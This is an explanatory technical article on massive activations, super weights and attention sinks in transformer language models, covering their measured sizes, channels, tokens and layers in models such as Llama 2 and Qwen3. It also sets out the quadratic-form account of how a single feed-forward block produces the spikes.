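# Massive activations and super weights in transformer language models

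## What happens to a token inside a transformer

Massive activations are a handful of internal values in a transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models, that are hundreds to thousands of times larger than the values around them. They occur at the same few coordinates whatever the input, and only on a few tokens (pieces of text), typically the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Yu, Wang and colleagues then described super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). These are single parameters that help to produce the massive activations, and removing them leaves a model unable to write text. A little earlier, researchers had described the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the model's attention although its meaning has little bearing on what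 follows.

These phenomena tend to occur together. Their outlying values are hard to store in the low-precision number formats used to run models efficiently. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) mentions this problem, along with effects on pruning and on the handling of long texts. Its first author is a different Sun from the first author of the 2024 paper. The proposed explanations all rely on a few ordinary parts of the transformer.

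### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

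Many vocabularies also contain a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker with no meaning of its own that software places in front of a text when the model is in use. "First token" here means whichever token comes first, whether or not it is this marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually prepare training data: they join all documents end to end, with markers at the boundaries, and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin with any token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2's developers put the marker in front of each paragraph before the cutting, and the first token of a piece ended up mostly random.

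The model looks up each token's vector in a table. In Llama 2 7B, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model keeps one vector per token and revises it step by step. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and each of its coordinates a channel (many papers write "feature dimension").

The revisions come from a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2 7B. Each layer consists of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by a feed-forward block (also "MLP" or "FFN"), which transforms each token's vector separately. Every block works from a normalized copy of the vector and adds its output to the original:

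$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_{l-1}))$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the token's vector before block $l$, $h_l$ is the vector after it, and $F_l$ is the block's own computation. An attention block also takes in the normalized vectors of the earlier tokens. Because the update is a sum, a block can only add to a channel, not overwrite it. If one block adds 50, the 50 stays there until some later block adds −50. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

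### RMSNorm and the length of the vector

The normalization step goes back to Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. Its predecessor, LayerNorm, subtracted the mean of the values and then divided by their spread. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that only the rescaling mattered. They dropped the subtraction, and across several models they got comparable quality with 7 to 64 percent less running time. For a vector $h$ with $d$ channels the formula is

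$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2} = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the ordinary length of the vector. Putting the second expression into the first gives $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$. The vector $h/\lVert h\rVert$ has length 1, so the result always has length $\sqrt{d}$, however long or short $h$ was. With 4,096 channels that length is 64.

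With four channels, normalization turns the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), which has length 5, into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The new length is 2, the square root of the number of channels. The vector (300, 400, 0, 0) gives the same output. The vector (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes very nearly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002), because the output length is fixed and one very large value pushes the others towards zero. No normalized value can exceed this length, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B.

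The original formula also multiplies each channel by a learned factor, the gain, so the length is 64 only before that multiplication. Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave the gain out of their equations because a weight matrix always follows and can absorb it.

### Attention, and why its shares add up to one

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each head has three matrices of its own, and with them it computes three shorter vectors from a token's normalized vector: a query, a key and a value, here of 128 numbers each. The head compares the query of one token with the keys of others to settle how much of each token's value to pass on. For token $t$ and an earlier token $j$ (or $t$ itself), with $d_{\text{head}}$ the number of entries in a query or key, it computes a score $s$ and then a share $A$:

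$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{s_{t,m}}}$$

The second formula is the softmax. The head's output for token $t$ is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its share $A_{t,j}$. The block then joins the outputs of all heads, and a final matrix maps them back to 4,096 channels so they can be added to the residual stream. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the distance between two tokens affects the score.

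The sum in the softmax stops at $t$ because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token. In code, a causal mask does this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes its share of the attention zero. The first token has nothing before it, so in every head all of its attention goes to itself.

Softmax shares are positive and add up to one. Suppose token $t$ can see three tokens with scores 4, 0 and 0. The shares are then about 96, 2 and 2 percent. If all three keys fit the query badly, with a score of −10 each, each share is still one third. A head therefore always distributes its full attention, even when nothing in the text is useful.

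Xiao and colleagues used this constraint to explain attention sinks, which they defined as tokens that collect attention regardless of their relevance. They wanted models to run on endless streams of text. Software can save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but they noticed that models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. With the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among; lower is better.) When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. It was 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so position mattered much more than content. They proposed that heads send surplus attention to the first tokens because softmax forces them to send it somewhere and nearly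 every later token can attend to those tokens. The line-break test supports the claim about position but does not by itself test the softmax explanation.

Gu and colleagues compare models by their sink ratio, the percentage of attention heads that have a sink, averaged over the layers. They take sequences of 64 tokens and average, for each head, the share of attention that the first token receives from all 64 positions. A head counts as having a sink if this average exceeds 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token about 0.07 on average. Llama 2 7B has a sink ratio of 92 percent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use the same threshold and sequence length but count a head if any position in the first half of the sequence exceeds 0.3, so they also count sinks on other early tokens, such as a full stop. Gu and colleagues state that there is no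 principled way to choose the threshold. They also found that the ratio tends to fall as sequences get longer, so two figures are comparable only at the same length.

### The feed-forward block

After attention has mixed information between tokens, the feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Llama-style models use a form known as SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested among several related designs. With $\tilde h$ for the normalized vector, the block computes

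$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn the 4,096 channels into a longer list of numbers, 11,008 of them in the Llama-style model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained for their experiments. The gate list then goes through the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero: 5 becomes 4.97, and −5 becomes −0.03. Multiplying the two lists pairwise gives 11,008 products, the hidden units. Finally $W_{\text{down}}$, the down-projection, combines the hidden units into 4,096 outputs, one for each channel of the residual stream.

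A single hidden unit $i$ is easier to follow:

$$z_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot \tilde h)\,(u_i \cdot \tilde h)$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are row $i$ of the gate and up matrices. Each dot product measures how far the token's vector points in the direction stored in that row. The hidden unit gets large only if both products are large in size and the gate product is positive. What the block adds to channel $k$ is then a weighted sum over all hidden units:

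$$F(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, z_i$$

The entry in row $k$ and column $i$ of the down-projection sets how strongly hidden unit $i$ contributes to channel $k$. Super weights are entries of this matrix, always in an early layer, and papers give their coordinates in the same order, channel first and hidden unit second.

Older transformers had only two matrices in this block, with a simpler function between them that set negative numbers to zero. Shazeer added the third matrix and cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the parameter count equal. On a task of filling in missing text, the logarithm of the perplexity fell from 1.677 to 1.636, though he offered no explanation for the gain.

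### Weights and activations

The entries of all these matrices are weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every text. The down-projection of one layer in the Llama-style model above has 4,096 × 11,008 weights, about 45 million. Activations are numbers that the model computes anew for each token of each input. Sun, Chen and colleagues use the word only for a single value in the residual stream after a layer has added its output. Their definition excludes values inside a block, such as hidden units, which engineers often call activations too. By this definition, a text of ten tokens gives Llama 2 7B about 41,000 activations after each layer. A massive activation exists only while the model is processing a text, whereas a super weight is stored in the model file.

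### Three ways to number the layers

Sources count layers differently, so the same place in a network appears under different numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues count layers from one and find that massive activations in Llama 2 7B first appear in the output of layer 2. The Hugging Face library, the standard software for open models, counts from zero. So does Apple's *The Super Weight*, a web page that lists the coordinates of known super weights. Its entry for Llama 2 7B is layer 1, or `layers[1]` in code. Sun, Canziani and colleagues number the blocks, 64 for 32 layers, with odd numbers for attention blocks and even numbers for feed-forward blocks. They find that the massive activations originate in block 4. All three numbers point to the feed-forward block of the second layer.

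| Feed-forward block | Layers from one | Hugging Face code | Blocks from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, second layer | layer 2 | `layers[1]` | block 4 |
| Llama 2 13B, fourth layer | layer 4 | `layers[3]` | block 8 |
| Any model, layer *n* | layer *n* | `layers[n-1]` | block 2*n* |

The attention block of layer *n* is block 2*n* − 1. Gu and colleagues instead use "block" for a whole layer, including both the attention and feed-forward parts. The first-generation Llama 7B has its super weight in `layers[2]`, which is the third layer and block 6, one layer later than in Llama 2 7B.

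## Where massive activations appear and how large they are

### The definition and the first measurements

Sun, Chen and colleagues loosely define a massive activation as a value in the residual stream whose magnitude (absolute value) exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude after the same layer. The second condition matters because ordinary values differ in scale between models, and a magnitude of 100 would not be unusual where the median is 10.

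The first measurements of massive activations, from 2024, cover three open models. The third, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, has eight alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and sends every token through two of them. The table gives activation magnitudes after one middle layer.

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 100th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
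| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 47 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 90.8 | 0.3 |

In Llama 2 7B, 99 percent of activation values are below about 1.1, while the largest is about 13,000 times the median. Sun, Chen and colleagues count at most four of the roughly 40,000 values as massive. Llama 2 13B has two massive activations, and its next largest value is 51. In Mixtral, the largest values decrease more gradually. The largest values in Llama 2 70B exceed 15,000.

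Massive activations can be negative. Across 100 texts, the two in Llama 2 13B averaged −1,278 and −788, with standard deviations of only 15 and 8. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507.

The fifth-largest value in Llama 2 7B exceeds 100 and is nearly 800 times the median, but it is not among the model's four massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues defined the term strictly, requiring the largest value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. They did not always apply this definition. For example, they recorded massive activations in one model they trained whose maximum of 1,512 was only about 490 times its median of 3.1.

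### Sizes in newer models

Owen and colleagues examined 18 open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemma 3 (2025), and found massive activations in 17 of them when the text began with a beginning-of-sequence token. The 17 include Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and three sizes of Gemma 3. The exception is OLMo 2 7B, although its predecessor, OLMo 7B, has them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in every model they studied from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families.

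Both groups also trained Llama-style models from scratch. The largest activation in Owen and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model was 1,416, against a median of 0.8. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, far fewer than Meta used, and its largest activation was 3,818. The two groups used different training data, so massive activations do not depend on one company's training recipe.

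Larger models tend to have larger spikes. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that the largest magnitudes increase with model size within the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and conjectures that width and depth are responsible. Llama 2 fits this trend only loosely, since its 13B model has smaller spikes than its 7B model.

According to Owen and colleagues, Gemma 3's massive activations were too large for float16, a 16-bit number format that developers often use to run models. Float16 cannot represent 65,536 or anything above it, so the software stored the values as infinity, and fine-tuning produced gradients that were not valid numbers. Owen and colleagues cite the developer Daniel Han, who traced the fault to successive normalization steps inside each layer, the last of which gave excessively large outputs. They had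 to run all their Gemma 3 experiments with 32-bit numbers.

Float16 loses precision well before it overflows. It keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. If a channel holds 2,622 and a block adds 0.5, the stored result is still 2,622.

### The channels

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur only in channels 1415 and 2533, whatever the text. The other models studied closely show the same concentration:

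| Model | Spike channels |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 |
| Llama 3 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 |

Mistral 7B, an earlier model from the makers of Mixtral, also has spikes in channel 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues took this as a hint that Mixtral began as a copy of Mistral 7B. Later evidence makes this more plausible. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of training that includes Pythia models, reports that the channels settle early in each run but differ between runs with different random seeds. The channels are therefore the same across inputs for one trained model, but the architecture doesn't determine them, so two independently trained models would share a channel only by coincidence.

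Massive activations mostly stay the same when a base model is trained further on conversations to become a chat assistant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at nearly the same positions and with nearly the same values in the chat versions of the Llama 2 and Mistral models. The exception was Mixtral, whose chat version no longer had massive activations on line breaks.

### The tokens

Models differ more in which tokens carry the spikes. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted the ones they examined into three patterns:

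| Spike tokens | Models |
|---|---|
| The first token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| The first token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| The first token, delimiters such as full stops and commas, and some words with little meaning of their own | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

Llama 2 7B has four massive activations, two on each spike token, when the text contains a full stop or line break, and two when it contains neither. In the third group of models, the words are typically "and", "of" or "from". In Llama 2 70B they also include numerals such as "2" in some contexts, for example in dates. Even in sequences of 4,096 tokens, Mixtral's spike tokens lie mostly near the beginning.

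Spikes appear far more reliably at the first position than anywhere else. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry of seven Llama and Qwen models as the first token, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the entries became spike tokens. The same entries rarely became spike tokens later in a text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tested sequences of five random tokens on Llama 3.2 1B to rule out any influence of meaning. In the example it presents, only the first token, a Czech word, had massive activations.

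There are clear exceptions, several involving the beginning-of-sequence token. Sun, Chen and colleagues left this marker out by default. When they added it, the spikes of Llama 2 7B and 13B stayed at the same positions in the text, while some of Mixtral's moved to the marker. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) tested Mistral 7B. In their example without the marker, the spike fell on the first full stop and the first token had none. With the marker in front, the spike fell on the marker instead. When they inserted the marker after the full stop, both tokens had spikes. The marker itself therefore triggers a spike in Mistral 7B, whereas in Llama 2 the first position has one whatever token is there. This example is also hard to reconcile with the table above, which lists the first token among Mistral 7B's spike tokens.

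Google's earlier Gemma models depend on the marker even more. Without it, Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 3 still had them, but they were much smaller. All of these models also predicted text less well without the marker. On WikiText, a standard collection of encyclopedia articles, Gemma 7B's perplexity rose from 6.4 to about 311 million. The loss of massive activations is not necessarily the only cause, because removing the marker probably also gives the model a kind of input that it rarely met in training.

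Owen and colleagues saw massive activations on meaningful words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon 7B. This weakens the idea that massive activations occur only on tokens with little meaning, at least outside the Llama family.

### The layers

Sun, Chen and colleagues tracked the three largest activations in each layer, averaged over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. In Llama 2 7B, these values jump suddenly after layer 2, stay almost level until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models and call it "rise-plateau-fall".

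Massive activations emerge early in models of very different depths. They first appear after layer 4 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Oh and colleagues trace them to layer 2 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. A single feed-forward block usually produces nearly all of the increase in magnitude.

Other families follow different patterns. Owen and colleagues report that the large values in Phi-2 and OPT, an open series from Meta, build up over many layers. In Falcon 2 11B they rise in several steps through the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models they keep climbing with depth, and in Gemma 7B they jump at the last layer. Owen and colleagues suggest that normalization causes the steady climb, since the climb appears only in models that normalize the output of each block as well as its input.

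### Five recurring properties

Sun, Canziani and colleagues condensed the observations into five properties, which any account of the mechanism has to explain:

1. Massive activations appear only in intermediate layers.
2. They appear only in a small number of channels.
3. The affected channels spike together.
4. The ratios between the spike channels stay almost fixed.
5. They appear only on a small number of tokens.

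The fourth property is already visible in the 2024 measurements. In Llama 2 7B, the ratio of the two largest magnitudes, 2,622 and 1,547, is 1.69, and the ratio of the next two, 802 and 477, is 1.68. We would expect such similar ratios if the first pair belongs to one token and the second pair to another, whose spikes are about a third as large. Mixtral's five largest values do not fit this pattern as closely.

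The list is based mainly on Llama and Qwen models. Gemma is an exception to the first property because its values are still rising, or jump, near the end of the network. The second property is the best supported, because Owen and colleagues confirm it in every architecture they tested.

### How massive activations differ from outlier features

Before 2024, researchers who compress models knew that some channels have unusually large values. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) described these as outlier features. An outlier feature is a whole channel that is large on many tokens, not a single value on one token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat outlier features and massive activations as one line of discovery, and credit Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations in large language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues regard the two as separate phenomena.

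Dettmers and colleagues count a channel as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25 percent of layers and on more than 6 percent of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. By this criterion, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier features and Llama 2 13B has 25. None of them is a spike channel, which supports distinguishing the two.

This result is partly expected. Two spike tokens in a text of 4,096 make up about 0.05 percent of the tokens, so spikes alone could not bring a channel past the 6 percent mark. The test does show that spike channels in these two models are not also large on ordinary tokens, since their values are enormous on one or two tokens and unremarkable on almost all the rest.

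*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that the massive activations of Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 appear in every token's vector, which contradicts the fifth property. Under the 2024 definition, a channel that is large on every token is an outlier feature, so the two groups of researchers may be describing different values in the same models.

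### Earlier sightings

Several papers observed parts of the phenomenon before it was named. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the early evidence to Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), who identified outlier dimensions in models the size of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Puccetti and colleagues (2022) linked such dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data.

Sun, Chen and colleagues cite two findings on GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found a few channels with values up to 3,000 in its second-to-last layer, which dominated standard measures of how similar two vectors are. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the length of the first token's vector grows much faster from layer to layer than that of other tokens. A single very large value can cause this. In the smallest GPT-2, a vector with a value of 1 in each of its 768 channels has a length of about 28, but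 a single value of 3,000 makes the length at least 3,000.

A third clue was an abnormally large weight that Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in one of Llama 2 13B's normalization steps. Setting that weight to zero caused a catastrophic drop in performance. The weight belongs to channel 2100, which Sun, Chen and colleagues later identified as a spike channel.

### A channel that is large at every position

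LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, shows a different pattern. Instead of writing from left to right, it fills in a sequence of masked tokens over several steps. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compares it with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a nearly identical architecture. In LLaDA-8B, channel 3848 is large at every token position through the first half of the layers, up to five times the size of the next-largest channel. These magnitudes are for the inputs to the attention blocks, so they are not comparable with the residual-stream values above.

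Removing channel 3848 made the model repeat a single word and cut its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 83 percent to zero. Removing channel 291, the highest-magnitude channel in Llama 3.1 8B, lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points. This comparison is weak evidence about massive activations in Llama, because channel 291 is not among the three spike channels of Llama 3 8B, the preceding release, and zeroing the spikes themselves severely damages Llama models.

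Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to the diffusion training objective. To test this, they trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their training objective, and they report that the diffusion objective accounts for the differences they had seen between layers. DREAM-7B, another diffusion model, does not show the pattern, but its developers started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model.

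Channels of this kind also appear outside diffusion models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found one in a vision transformer trained to reconstruct masked parts of images, where channel 927 was uniformly large across all tokens. They did not count it as a massive activation.

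## How one feed-forward block produces the spike

A token's vector has ordinary values when it enters the network, but a few layers later it can contain values in the thousands. Researchers find where these values come from by comparing the residual stream after each block with the output of that block alone. In most Llama and Qwen models, one or two blocks produce nearly all of the increase.

### The step-up block

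Sun, Canziani and colleagues use the term "step-up block" for a block that adds the extreme values. Before this block, a spike token's values are about as large as those of any other token. The table gives their block numbers and the corresponding layers, counted from one.

| Model | Layers in the model | Step-up block | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 8 | 4 |
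| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 8 and 10 | 4 and 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 14 | 7 |

All of these are feed-forward blocks, and only Qwen2.5 7B has two.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, measured the jump by the length of the whole vector. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the average length for first tokens was 3.49 before the feed-forward block and 932.25 after it, a 267-fold increase. The first token probably carries the weaker of the two pairs of spikes in the 2024 measurements of this model, 802 and 477, because that pair gives a vector a length of 933, close to this average.

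The location of the jump does not depend on the input. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, tested Qwen3 4B on questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and open-ended text, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The first token's vector always jumped in layer 7, which they call the massive emergence layer. The jump also occurs in one layer when the input is not ordinary text. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, further trained Llama 3.2 3B to transcribe speech from sound and video, and traced its massive activations to the feed-forward block of layer 2.

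Some models depart from this pattern. The vectors jump at several layers in Phi-3 Medium, according to Wang and colleagues, and grow in several steps in Falcon 2 11B. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that massive activations emerge early in a small GPT model, in Pythia 160M and in vision transformers, but increase gradually, with no clear starting point, in ResNet18, an image network that is not a transformer.

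Models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation, differ more. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tracks each token of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models with different proportions of full (ordinary) attention. Where full attention is rare, "Summer" and the first full stop have separate spikes just before the full-attention layers. As full attention becomes more common, the spikes merge into the usual plateau. Several blocks must take part in creating a spike that rises and falls several times, so the single early step seen in models with full attention throughout may not be a feature of transformers in general.

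### A feed-forward block that squares its input

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the jump with the formula for a single hidden unit, $z_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot \tilde h)\,(u_i \cdot \tilde h)$, where $\tilde h$ is the normalized vector and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are rows of the gate and up matrices. They ran 1,024 sentences of web text through Llama 2 7B and compared the list of gate products before and after the SiLU function. For spike tokens in the step-up block, the list kept nearly the same direction and length. They therefore treat SiLU as the identity function for these tokens, which gives

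$$z_i \approx (g_i \cdot \tilde h)\,(u_i \cdot \tilde h)$$

Both factors contain the same vector, so doubling $\tilde h$ would quadruple the hidden unit. The down-projection then adds up the hidden units for each output channel $k$:

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i \cdot \tilde h)(u_i \cdot \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

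Such expressions are called quadratic forms. $U_k$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of coefficients. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ determines how much the product of input channels $a$ and $b$ contributes to output channel $k$. Since $\tilde h_a \tilde h_b$ equals $\tilde h_b \tilde h_a$, we can replace each pair of mirrored entries by their average without changing the result. This gives the symmetric table $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$.

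A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $s_1, s_2, \dots$, its eigenvectors, each with a number $\lambda_j$, its eigenvalue. With eigenvectors of length 1, the quadratic form becomes a sum of squares:

$$\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Each term measures how far the token's vector extends along one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. For the spike channels of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than all the others. The remaining channels have no such outlier. For a spike channel we can therefore keep just the largest term, with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ and eigenvector $s$. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ the length $\sqrt{d}$, so $s \cdot \tilde h$ equals $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Squaring gives

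$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The last line of the preprint's derivation omits the squares and prints $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. The result above follows from the derivation's previous line, which has the squared projection.

With $d = 4{,}096$, the output lies between zero and 4,096 times the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. A random vector has a squared projection of about 1 on average, so its output is around $\lambda_k$. A vector at 60 degrees to $s$ has a cosine of 0.5, and its output is $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. In this many dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to $s$, which explains why few tokens have spikes.

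Sun, Canziani and colleagues also looked in the weights for the source of the large eigenvalue. They computed the Frobenius norm of $U_k$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, for every channel in every feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. The norms were exceptionally large only for the spike channels, and only in the step-up block and the late blocks that cancel the spikes. The outliers in Llama 3 8B were also that model's three spike channels.

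Two features of the weights cause this. In the spike channels, the down-projection has a few abnormally large entries, each belonging to one hidden unit, and these hidden units have nearly parallel gate and up rows. For a single hidden unit, the symmetric version of $g_i u_i^\top$ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_i \cdot u_i \pm \lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert\right)$$

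If the rows are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are plus and minus half the product of the rows' lengths. If the rows are parallel, one eigenvalue is the full product and the other is zero, so all the amplification is in a single direction and the hidden unit computes the square of a single dot product.

SwiGLU does this efficiently, but models with other feed-forward designs also develop massive activations when researchers train them from scratch.

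### Why the spike channels rise together

The matrices $S_k$ of the different spike channels have nearly the same leading eigenvector. We would expect this if one hidden unit, or several with parallel rows, writes most of the output. Hidden unit $i$ feeds every output channel, and only its weight $W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}$ differs between them. $S_k$ is then approximately the same matrix for every $k$ multiplied by a different number, so the eigenvector is the same and the eigenvalues are proportional to the entries in column $i$ of the down-projection. For two spike channels $k$ and $m$,

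$$\frac{F(\tilde h)_k}{F(\tilde h)_m} \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_m} \approx \frac{W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}}{W_{\text{down}}^{(m,i)}}$$

The token determines the size of the spike through $\cos^2\theta$, which is the same for every spike channel, so the channels rise together in a fixed ratio that does not depend on the token.

This explains the nearly equal ratios within the two pairs of spikes in Llama 2 7B. The stronger pair is about 3.3 times as large as the weaker, so by the formula, the cosine for the token with the weaker spikes is lower by a factor of about 1.8, the square root of 3.3.

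Because the squared cosine in the formula is never negative, each spike channel has the same sign as its eigenvalue on every token. This fits Llama 2 7B, where one of the two largest spikes is positive and the other is negative.

### One input channel in Llama 3.2 1B

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues describe a simpler direction. They examined the input to the step-up block of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 channels and 8,192 hidden units. In the earlier example of five random tokens, only the first token had a spike. Its value in channel 894 was 8.807, and all its other channels were below 2 in magnitude. The other four tokens had values of 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029 in channel 894. They call channel 894 the massive activation gating channel and propose that a large enough value in it triggers the spike.

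Their explanation begins with a theorem about what happens when a single input channel $c$ has a very large value $x$. For hidden unit $i$, the gate and up products are

$$g_i \cdot \tilde h = x\,g_{i,c} + a_i, \qquad u_i \cdot \tilde h = x\,u_{i,c} + b_i$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ collect the contributions of the remaining channels and do not depend on $x$. As $x$ grows, the first term in each product dominates. SiLU then leaves the gate product almost unchanged if $g_{i,c}$ is positive and reduces it almost to zero if $g_{i,c}$ is negative. The hidden unit approaches $x^2 g_{i,c} u_{i,c}$ in the first case and becomes negligible in the second. Adding up the hidden units gives

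$$F(\tilde h) = x^2 \sum_i \alpha_i\,\omega_i + o(x^2), \qquad \alpha_i = \begin{cases} g_{i,c}\,u_{i,c}\,\lVert w_i\rVert & \text{if } g_{i,c} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is column $i$ of the down-projection, $\omega_i$ is the same column rescaled to length 1, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$. The theorem is the same for a large negative $x$, except that the gate entry must be negative.

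The theorem applies to every input channel of every SwiGLU block, so it does not by itself explain why channel 894 is special. To find out, Mao and colleagues calculated the coefficients $\alpha_i$ for all 2,048 channels from the weights alone. For channel 894, a single hidden unit, number 1417, accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients. The other hidden units account for the remaining 0.02 percent, so the norm of their coefficients is about 1.4 percent of the total norm ($\sqrt{0.0002} \approx 0.014$).

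Channel 894 has the most concentrated coefficients of any channel. On a scale from 0 (an even spread over the 8,192 hidden units) to 9.011 (a single nonzero coefficient), it scored 9.009, while the average channel scored 2.908.

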